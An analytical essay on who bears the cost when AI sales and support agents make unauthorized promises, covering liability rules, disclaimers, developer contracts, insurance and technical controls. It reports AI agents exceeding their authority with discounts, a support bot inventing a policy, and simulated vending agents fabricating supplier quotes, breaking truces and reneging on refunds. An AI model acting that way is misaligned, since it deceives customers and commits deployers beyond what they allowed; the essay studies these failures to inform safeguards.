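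Even perfect foresight wouldn't cover every case. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear whatever risk is left. Strict liability would shift that risk to the firm, much as an always-bound rule does for promises. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep fault as the general test but would not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

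The choice of test can also weaken safety. Kolt cites a warning that if liability depends on how much control a firm has over its agent, firms can avoid liability by failing to control their agents. Apparent authority doesn't have this flaw, because it depends on what the firm led customers to believe. Kolt also worries that holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general ones might lead large developers to avoid building specialized agents, leaving that work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

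All of these rules are weaker when the possible harm is much larger than the firm's worth. A shop worth $2 million can lose no more than that, so liability gives it no greater reason to prevent a $200 million disaster than a $2 million one. Sometimes nobody may be able to find the deployer, in which case neither contract nor tort law can put pressure on it. Shruti Rajagopalan writes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility.

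## Passing the cost on: disclaimers, supplier contracts and insurance

A deployer can also reduce its losses by getting someone else to pay for the agent's errors, and a notice on the website is the cheapest way to try. Suppose the shop with 100,000 conversations a month posts a notice that defeats 60% of claims over its agent's unauthorized promises. Even if every customer would otherwise have claimed, the $20,000 control would then save only $19,200 a month, so the shop won't buy it. Whether a notice can defeat that many claims depends on its content and where customers see it.

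### General warnings and specific limits

Many chat windows carry a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", partly because AI developers ask for it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, a deployer must tell its users not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them.

This warning does little to weaken the laptop customer's apparent authority argument, which depends on what the shop led customers to believe about the agent's power to set prices. Human clerks also make mistakes, and customers still assume that clerks have authority to sell. Also, the customer can check the $840 price only on the shop's own payment page, which shows the same figure.

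The warning has more effect on a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance. A warning helped the company in Hangzhou, although the Hamm court gave little weight to the argument that everyone knows chatbots err. The warning could hurt the shop if it argues that the price was a mistake. A customer who has read the warning has slightly more reason to doubt an odd price, but the warning is also written proof that the shop knew its agent's prices could be wrong and let the website charge them anyway. An American court could treat that as accepting the risk.

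A specific limit, such as "this assistant cannot agree prices", is much stronger. The English High Court upheld one in *Overbrooke Estates v Glencombe Properties* (1974). A property owner's auction particulars stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. The buyer complained that the auctioneers had misinformed it about the local council's plans, but it still had to complete the purchase, because a principal may publicly limit its agent's authority. Such a limit also helps the laptop shop argue mistake, because a customer who knows that the assistant can't agree prices has reason to suspect an error when it gives them 30% off.

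But the notice has to be true. If the shop routinely honors the agent's 10% discounts, returning customers have good reason to ignore a notice saying the agent can't give discounts. An accurate notice ("this assistant can take up to 10% off") would prompt every customer to ask for 10%, and the shop would rarely sell a laptop for more than $1,080. A shop that wants to haggle therefore has to hide its limit and give up the protection of a notice.

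### The notice in the chat window and in the terms

Suppose the shop puts "this assistant cannot agree prices" directly above the box where customers type. Until payment, a customer who has been offered $840 has a weak claim to that price. But if the payment page then charges $840, the customer can argue that the shop confirmed the price through that page, not through the agent. The notice therefore protects the shop reliably only if the checkout gets its prices from a source other than the agent, and such a checkout would have caught the error without the notice.

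If the same sentence appears only in the website terms, behind a link at the bottom of the page, it does not change what a customer believes unless they open the link. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller had canceled an order for two heavily discounted tablets and tried to enforce an arbitration clause in its website terms. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the clause because a link on every page was not enough to show that the buyer knew about the terms or had agreed to them.

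If the customer has to tick a box accepting the terms, those terms probably become part of the contract. A court must then reconcile the clause with the $840 on the order, and courts usually give more weight to what the parties specifically agreed than to standard wording.

A different clause, which many online shops use, would serve the shop better. It makes an order only the customer's offer, which the shop accepts when it ships the goods. Because the laptop is still in the warehouse, there may be no contract yet under such a clause, and the manager could cancel without arguing about authority or mistake. The shop would then have little legal reason to prevent pricing errors that its staff will notice before shipping.

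| Notice | In the chat window | In linked website terms |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | Little effect on the sale; some effect on a misrepresentation claim | Almost no effect |
| "This assistant cannot agree prices" | A strong defense, unless the checkout charges the agent's price | Weak, and still uncertain if the customer ticked a box |
| "No contract until we ship" | A strong defense before shipping | A strong defense before shipping, if the customer accepted the terms |

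### Limits from unfair-terms law

Under a 1993 European Union directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including one that limits a seller's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 lists a nearly identical term, and its fairness test covers notices as well as contract terms.

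The entry is aimed at firms that sell through a representative and then disown the deal, so a shop shouldn't escape it by arguing that software isn't an agent, even though the drafters had human salespeople in mind. The entry is a bigger threat to the clause in the website terms than to the notice in the chat window. A customer who reads the notice first never forms the false belief, while one who discovers the clause afterwards loses something the shop's agent had promised.

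American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they usually look for both an unfair bargaining process and a harsh result, and canceling a laptop order with a full refund is not very harsh. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act may help the customer more, because it prohibits misrepresenting the authority of a "salesperson, representative, or agent" to negotiate the final terms of a sale. If the Act covers software, a shop risks a claim when it invites customers to haggle with its AI agent but states in its terms that the agent cannot agree to anything.

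### Telling customers that the agent is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires the provider of a system that deals directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. Houthoff's *AI Act* says the purpose is to prevent deception and let people make informed decisions, and gives customer service chatbots as an example. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that has a sales agent built and brands it as its own may therefore be a provider, even if another company trained the model.

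The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the changes left the substance of the transparency duties alone. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) adds that only certain obligations under Article 50 were deferred. The main one is the marking of AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to comply with it, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* states that chatbot disclosure has no such grace period.

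Disclosing that the assistant is an AI weakens the laptop customer's case only slightly, because a 30% discount is still believable from an AI. Disclosure matters more at 60% off, because a customer who knows they are texting software should consider that it may be malfunctioning. Without disclosure, the customer may think they are texting a salesperson who has a reason to clear stock.

If the shop calls its agent "Sam from the sales team" and never says that Sam is an AI, it breaches Article 50. The breach doesn't make Sam's promises binding, but it would be useful evidence that the customer's belief was reasonable. Disclosure also doesn't make the agent more accurate, since the shop can meet the duty just as easily with an unreliable agent.

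### What developers' contracts leave with the deployer

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the shop would find it very difficult to recover its losses from the developer. The terms provide output "as is", with no warranty of accuracy. They also exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence. OpenAI's services agreement, published in May 2025, has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy.

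If the shop pays its developer $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000, while a year of unauthorized promises is worth $720,000. The shop probably wouldn't recover even the $24,000, because it must first show that the developer broke the contract. OpenAI warrants only that its services will materially match their documentation, and a model that sometimes ignores a discount limit may well meet that standard.

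Both companies offer customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal liability, but only for intellectual-property claims. OpenAI's customers must in turn indemnify it against claims related to their own applications. If the laptop buyer sued OpenAI for building a careless model, the shop might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering forbidden uses and claims related to inputs, but it might still apply here because the buyer's question about the price is an input.

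Newer terms for agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions its agents take, the content they share and the transactions they make on a user's behalf. The terms also require users to set limits and provide oversight suited to the task.

Under these contracts, a developer whose model breaks the 10% rule may lose the shop's business, but nothing else. The risk of losing customers puts real pressure on developers if deployers measure how often each model breaks its instructions and switch to one that does so less. But a small shop sees too few errors to compare models well.

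Caps are reasonable because the developer often can't tell how much is at stake. The same model might negotiate the price of a laptop or a cargo ship for the same fee. If the developer had to cover every loss, it would raise its fees for careful and careless deployers alike, and the shop would have less reason to check prices itself. This argument works well for errors that come from the shop's own instructions, but it is less convincing for a flaw in the model that causes the same error at thousands of shops, since only the developer can fix that.

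The intellectual-property indemnities suggest a better arrangement. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A developer could similarly cover unauthorized discounts only if the shop's checkout compares every price with a minimum, which would give both the developer and the shop a reason to take care. Neither company's standard terms include such an offer, though a large deployer might negotiate one.

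### What insurers now exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because nothing in the wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that a single mistake by one system can lead to thousands of identical claims, and they have few past losses to base prices on.

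In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. These policies mainly cover a firm for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes slander. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The broadest of the three also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage.

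These exclusions hardly affect the $840 laptop, because even without them a general liability policy ordinarily wouldn't cover a broken price promise that lost the customer only money. The exclusions matter much more if the agent tells customers that a rival sells stolen computers.

It is unclear how many policies now contain a generative AI exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use ISO's exclusion forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer add an exclusion but doesn't show how often the insurer has done so. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's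 *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer in the same article expects some insurers to avoid broad exclusions because they make a policy harder to sell.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote the exclusion closest to the laptop dispute for other kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover for mistakes in a firm's professional work. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which extends to "promises, or agreements actually or allegedly made by a chatbot". A shop whose policy had that clause would itself pay for the $840 sale.

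An insurance exclusion for AI leaves the loss with the deployer, so in principle it strengthens the incentive to take care, but only if the deployer knows about it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviews Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies don't know they have lost cover. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the subject. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that firms will use less AI if they can't insure it, though that would be a good result where an agent's errors cost more than the agent saves.

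### Policies for AI errors

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article republished by Armilla, explains that an error alone doesn't trigger payment. The AI must have performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by giving correct answers 85% of the time after starting at 95%. Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected.

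The laptop shop's agent makes unauthorized promises in 0.4% of conversations. If an insurer measured that rate at the start and covered only an unexpected rise above it, the policy would pay the shop nothing as long as the rate never changed. The shop would therefore still have a reason to reduce its ordinary error rate.

Cowbell's policy for small American firms, launched in November 2026, has a broader trigger. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that it applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope, acts without required approval or produces inaccurate output. One of the insurer's examples, a quoting agent that gets stuck in a loop and sends customers wrong prices, resembles the laptop sale. As Bacudo describes it, however, the policy's liability cover is for claims such as discrimination, infringement and physical damage. The shop would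 have to argue that its missing $240 was a "direct transaction loss", which the policy may also cover.

Errors-and-omissions policies also often exclude liability that a firm takes on by contract, and Armilla advises vendors to ask whether this leaves their guarantees uninsured. A firm that is liable for negligence over what its chatbot said, as Air Canada was, may therefore have better cover than a firm that owes the same sum under a contract its chatbot made. Even a general technology policy that covers AI may pay little for it. A broker quoted in the Financial Times article gave the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $25,000 for AI-related liabilities.

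### Whether insurance enforces care or weakens it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to use insurance to improve AI agents. It combines a safety standard, independent audits designed to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to the results (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, a voice-agent vendor that holds the certificate, says in *What is AIUC-1* that the standard has 51 requirements. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, these include safeguards against invented answers, and outside experts must test for invented and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. These tests should catch outputs such as an invented refund policy or an $840 price.

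Other insurers also look at the agent before they sell cover. Cowbell assesses how a firm monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern them. An executive at Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers behind Armilla's policy, said Chaucer would refuse to insure systems that break down too often. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports on Harbor, a start-up that wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

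An insurer can also learn things a single deployer can't. If 500 small shops each found four unauthorized promises, their insurer would have records of 2,000, enough to see which models and precautions work. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued more generally in 2012 that insurers often regulate their customers' safety better than the state does.

However, people may take less care when an insurer pays for their losses, which economists call moral hazard. If the laptop shop paid a fixed premium for full cover, the $20,000 control would save it nothing. If the insurer cut the premium by the $48,000 in monthly losses that the control prevents, the shop would buy the control and gain $28,000, as it would without insurance. So insurance needn't weaken the shop's incentive to prevent losses, provided the insurer can verify the control and knows how much it reduces losses.

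That condition is hard to meet at present. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents, so an insurer that reuses its old questionnaire may reward the wrong precautions. A vendor's certificate is also weak evidence about instructions that a shop has since rewritten. Chubb suggests that buyers ask which controls their insurer expects and whether these are implicit conditions of cover. A firm that doesn't know what its insurer expects can hardly be responding to those expectations. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers generally do much less to reduce risk than their supporters suppose.

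The argument may not matter much for small promises. Most business policies have a deductible, an amount the firm pays before the insurer pays anything, and a single $150 refund will be far below it. The shop pays for its routine errors whether or not it has insurance. Insurance matters when a faulty update makes the agent promise $150 to 20,000 customers before anyone notices, at a cost of $3 million. Moral hazard is a bigger danger in such cases, because an insured shop might skimp on monitoring that would have stopped the promises after an hour. The insurer also has the most reason to require monitoring in these cases.

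Insurance puts little pressure on the developer. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it gets no better rights than the customer had. If the shop accepted the agent's output "as is" and agreed to cap the developer's liability at $24,000, its insurer is bound by the same terms. Insurers could still charge more to cover agents built on unreliable models, which would reduce those developers' sales.

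## How deployers limit what agents can commit to, and how well it works

The laptop shop told its agent in writing not to give more than 10% off, but the agent gave 30% off anyway. A language model reads written instructions as text, alongside whatever the customer types. It usually follows the instructions, but nothing forces it to. A deployer also can't write down every limit in advance, a problem that Riedl and Desai find in both agency law and computer science. Deployers who want more certainty therefore enforce limits outside the model, through ordinary code or staff.

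### Limits on actions and limits on words

An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions that the deployer's software lets the model call. To refund a customer, the model writes a request such as "refund order 5512, $150", and ordinary code carries it out. If the shop adds a line to that code that rejects refunds above $100, no customer can talk the agent into paying out more.

The agent's messages usually go straight to the customer without a check. An agent with no refund tool can still write "I've approved your $150 refund", and the shop may owe the money if it assigned the agent to handle refunds. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money through its messages alone.

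The same gap appeared in Project Vend, an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude model run small shops in its offices. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop agent could research suppliers and take orders but needed a human to pay for each purchase. An engineer asked it to lock in a price for onions in January. The agent and a second AI agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree to a deal in which the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions and the shop would cover any price above $0.65 a pound. If onions had reached $1.65, the shop would have owed $400, even though the agent would have bought nothing.

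The deal fell through only because a colleague knew that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The agent also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, until someone told it that it had no authority to hire people.

### From the customer's question to the reply

Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent with controls on both what it does and what it says. A customer asks whether the laptop's $1,200 price is negotiable, and the system does the following.

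1. The agent searches a database of the shop's policies and retrieves the passage on laptop discounts.
2. It asks a pricing tool for permission to quote $840. The tool compares that with the $1,080 minimum and refuses.
3. If the agent asks for an exception, the request goes to an employee, who approves or rejects it.
4. The agent drafts a reply. Before the customer sees it, another program looks for prices, refunds and other promises, and holds the message back if it contains one that neither the tool nor the employee approved.
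5. The system records the agent's instructions at the time, its requests, any approvals and the final message.

| Control | Stops an $840 payment | Stops the agent from writing "$840 is fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Usually | Usually |
| Minimum price in the checkout code | Yes | No |
| Employee approval of exceptions | Yes, if the employee reads the request | No |
| Policy text from a database | No | Sometimes |
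| Check on outgoing messages | No | Mostly |
| Log | No | No |

The minimum price is the most reliable control, but someone has to choose the number and decide what it covers. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A $6 limit on eggs would have stopped that purchase, while a $50 limit on each purchase would not, but the egg limit might leave the household without eggs during a bird-flu outbreak.

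Looking up the policy helps only if the agent repeats it correctly. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page and contradicted it in the same answer. A safer design lets the model choose a passage from a policy database but has ordinary code paste it into the reply word for word. If the database has nothing on the question, the agent passes the customer to a person. The model can still pick the wrong passage, and the deployer has to keep the database up to date.

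Promises are harder to filter than the clinic's specialist titles, which its software could find by looking for one German word. A filter that looks for dollar amounts will miss "I can take a third off". A second language model can catch that sentence, but it takes time and raises false alarms. At the shop with 100,000 conversations a month, 400 contain an unauthorized promise. If the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 360 bad conversations and 996 harmless ones, so nearly three out of four alarms will be false. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take an employee about 45 hours a month.

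Logs let the shop measure how often the agent breaks its limits and show whether a customer manipulated it, but they don't prevent anything during the conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that logs can help a company prove that a user authorized an agent to act. For that purpose, the log has to include the instructions in force at the time, because the deployer may have rewritten them since. A log can also hurt the deployer, for example by proving that the deployer had watched the agent break the same limit for months.

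### Signed mandates

A deployer can also tell the other party what its agent is allowed to do. A notice in the chat window works for a human customer, but another company's software needs a version it can read and check. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers can use protocols to tell third parties the limits of an agent's authority. Technology companies are developing several protocols for purchases by AI agents, including Google's Agent Payment Protocol.

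A signed mandate is one way to communicate those limits. Suppose a consumer wants an assistant to buy a laptop. The consumer's software writes the permission as data, such as "one laptop, at most $1,100, until Friday", and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. The seller's system reads the mandate before it accepts the order, and rejects a $1,300 laptop or an order for two.

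A mandate that the seller's system can read would largely solve the problem of the assistant that buys 100 mugs for someone who wanted one. A seller whose system has read "one mug" can't reasonably believe that the assistant has authority to buy 100. But a mandate also makes it harder for the consumer to disown a purchase within its limits, such as a slow laptop bought for $1,100 when the mandate allowed that price.

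A mandate that stated the 10% limit would spoil the shop's haggling, just as an accurate notice in the chat window would. The shop could instead have its pricing code sign each quote it approves, and announce that only signed quotes count. A buyer's software could detect that the $840 quote was unsigned, but the buyer wouldn't learn that $1,080 was available.

A similar design works for people who can't check a signature. The shop could have its pricing code generate a "buy at this price" button, and could post a notice above the text box that only the button makes an offer. If the agent writes "$840 is fine", no button appears, and the customer has good reason to doubt the price. The notice would be true, and it wouldn't reveal the shop's minimum price.

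### Discounts in Anthropic's shop

In Project Vend, an AI agent had wide authority and customers pressured it. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, began the project in 2025 with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model sold goods from a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office, talked to customers over Slack, and could change the checkout prices.

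Employees talked the agent into offering many discount codes. It let other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

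For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it better tools, including one that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, whose rules required its approval for all financial decisions. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half.

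Approval worked less well than those numbers suggest, because other concessions grew. Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Seymour Cash also refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic thought the business might have become profitable despite this chief executive. A deployer that caps discounts should therefore also cap refunds, credits and gifts, or set one limit on the combined value of all four.

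Seymour Cash also ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. When they checked each other's work on the onion contract, neither found a problem. Deployers who use a second model to check messages could run into the same failure.

Anthropic had more success when it made the agent follow a procedure. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, the agent had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

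It's hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions over overlapping periods and had no other shop to compare against. Its staff had also grown tired of pestering the agent for deals, which would have reduced the discounts anyway. The results were worse when Anthropic gave control to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism, the newspaper's shop started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, even though it too had an AI chief executive.

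Unlike most shoppers, many customers in these trials were trying to make the agent fail. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales, all in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. An ordinary shop would have fewer customers who attack its agent for fun, though some might do it for money.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs now has agents running full shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. A lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said he didn't think humans could run these businesses much better. However, an agent can make a good profit while still promising things its deployer never approved.

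### Tests in simulation

Researchers at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, introduced a more direct test of policy-following, called tau-bench, in 2024. A language model plays a customer who wants something such as a return or a flight change, and the agent being tested has a written policy and a set of tools. At the end, the test compares the shop's or airline's database with what it would contain if the agent had followed the policy. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer certain required information.

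Checking the database is a good test of an agent's actions but a weaker test of what it tells customers. An agent could pass by not recording a forbidden refund, even if it told the customer that the money was coming. A deployer worried about binding promises would also have to check the conversation for statements the policy doesn't allow.

The test also measured whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats the same task. An agent that follows the policy in 95% of attempts would get through eight attempts without an error only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent. A deployer with thousands of customers will see failures even if none appear in a short demonstration.

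A different risk is that an agent makes a promise and then breaks it, as happened in Andon Labs' simulated business test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. But Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then backed out.

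Later models did not follow a steady trend. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the later Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival sellers. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competitive version of the test.

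The early shop agent gave too much away, while these later ones kept money that customers could fairly expect. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since each model in the simulation was told to maximize its bank balance. Either kind of agent can create liability. If an agent promises a refund and doesn't pay it, the customer still has the promise in writing, and the deployer may not find out until the customer complains. A deployer that picks its model by profit alone may also choose one that treats customers badly, because unpaid refunds raise profit.

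### What firms changed after an incident

BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer about C$7,000 too much for his car. The dealership then changed its procedures so that only human employees present buyback offers and customers know when they are dealing with AI, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. Canadian Auto Dealer argues that "authority must match risk". In those terms, the chatbot kept low-risk jobs, such as booking appointments, but could no longer commit the dealership's money.

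Publicity seems to have caused the change, since the dealership honored the offer only after CBC called. The law may have played some part, because Canadian firms already had the Air Canada decision as a warning. But that decision was more than two years old by then, and it hadn't led the dealership to have a person check Quinn's offers.

The new procedure should catch an error like this one if the employee compares the offer with the car's value, but it wouldn't help much if the employee just passed on the chatbot's number.

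In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, recounts that a support email from "Sam" called this expected behavior under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy didn't exist. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and users reported canceling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," as eWeek reports. A security update had caused the logouts.

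The company refunded the user and began labeling AI-written support emails, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025), but kept AI as the first filter for email support. Cancellations and bad publicity both pushed it to act, and their effects are hard to separate because the posts that embarrassed the company also prompted the cancellations. Contract law would have added almost no pressure, because Sam, the support bot, had announced a restriction, and no customer would sue to enforce one. With the label, customers can see that they are reading AI output, but the bot can still invent another policy.

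Aesthetify, the German clinic, added its word filter after a legal warning letter. Its fix was the most technical of the three, perhaps because the letter threatened a specific consequence if the same words appeared again. But the clinic was responding to the law on misleading advertising, not to the risk of a binding promise.

None of these firms was responding to a ruling that its agent's promise was binding. But three cases can't show that such rulings have no effect, and the selection favors firms that embarrassed themselves publicly, because journalists rarely hear about a firm whose lawyer reads the Air Canada decision and removes the refund policy from the chatbot's list of subjects.

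### California's right to reach a person

A deployer that fears binding promises might give its customers only a bot that can't agree to anything. California's Assembly Bill 1609 will make this harder for large firms from January 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the bill covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and customers whose account address is in California.

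A covered business must offer a simple way to ask for a human during its regular hours, on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or set an appointment within one business day. Once the customer reaches a person, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. It also can't present a chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable customer would probably be misled.

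Lobbying made the bill considerably milder. According to GovTech, its author, Rick Chavez Zbur, first wanted a five-minute limit for reaching a person, and lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. In a letter about an earlier draft, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) objected to fixed service hours from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., a ten-minute limit on total hold time and the inclusion of free services. The final text uses each firm's own regular hours, allows a total wait of an hour and leaves out free services.

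Enforcement is limited too. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. The 15-minute rule doesn't apply to requests by email, so it wouldn't have helped the Cursor users who wrote to Sam. Cursor's maker also had about $100 million in annual revenue at the time, well below the threshold.

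For unauthorized promises, the bigger gap in the law is that it doesn't require the person who answers to have authority to do anything. It defines a customer service agent as a human who provides service or support, so a firm could staff the line with people who only repeat that the chatbot was wrong. Still, a large firm can no longer avoid all staff costs by using only a chatbot. If it has to pay for human staff anyway, letting them approve exceptions costs less than before.

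PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handoff to a human into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. That pricing makes handoffs cheaper for deployers, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to design an AI that finishes conversations itself, which a cautious deployer may not want.

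### The costs of narrow authority

An agent that can't agree to much will turn away good business. Project Vend's first agent did this even though no rule prohibited the sale. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A strict limit would produce many more replies like that, and the deployer's records would show the lost sales less clearly than they show an unauthorized discount.

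Customers also dislike waiting. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults in which more than half would give an automated system only three minutes before leaving. More than half also said they try to get around chatbots. But 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in finding that people want better ones. Even so, some customers will leave if a manager takes ten minutes to approve a discount.

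Another weakness of approval is that staff may stop reading the requests. Suppose an employee at the large laptop shop must approve all 20,000 promises its agent proposes each month. Only 400 are unauthorized, so someone who clicks "approve" every time will be right 98% of the time. Reading them properly, at one minute each, would take about 333 hours, roughly two full-time jobs. The employee has little reason to do that, especially if a manager measures how quickly they process requests.

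An unread approval can leave the shop worse off than no approval. If the agent offers $840 on its own, the shop can argue that it never allowed the price. But if an employee with authority over discounts clicked "approve" without reading the request, the customer can argue that the shop actually authorized the sale. The log will show who approved the request and when, and perhaps that it was open for two seconds.

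The shop can avoid most of this by letting code handle the ordinary cases. The pricing tool can automatically approve any laptop sale at $1,080 or more and reject most requests below that. An employee then reviews only the requests that might justify a lower price, such as one for a laptop with a damaged box or one from a school that wants 30 laptops. If there are 20 of these a day, the employee can read each one, and enough of them will need to be rejected to make the review worthwhile.
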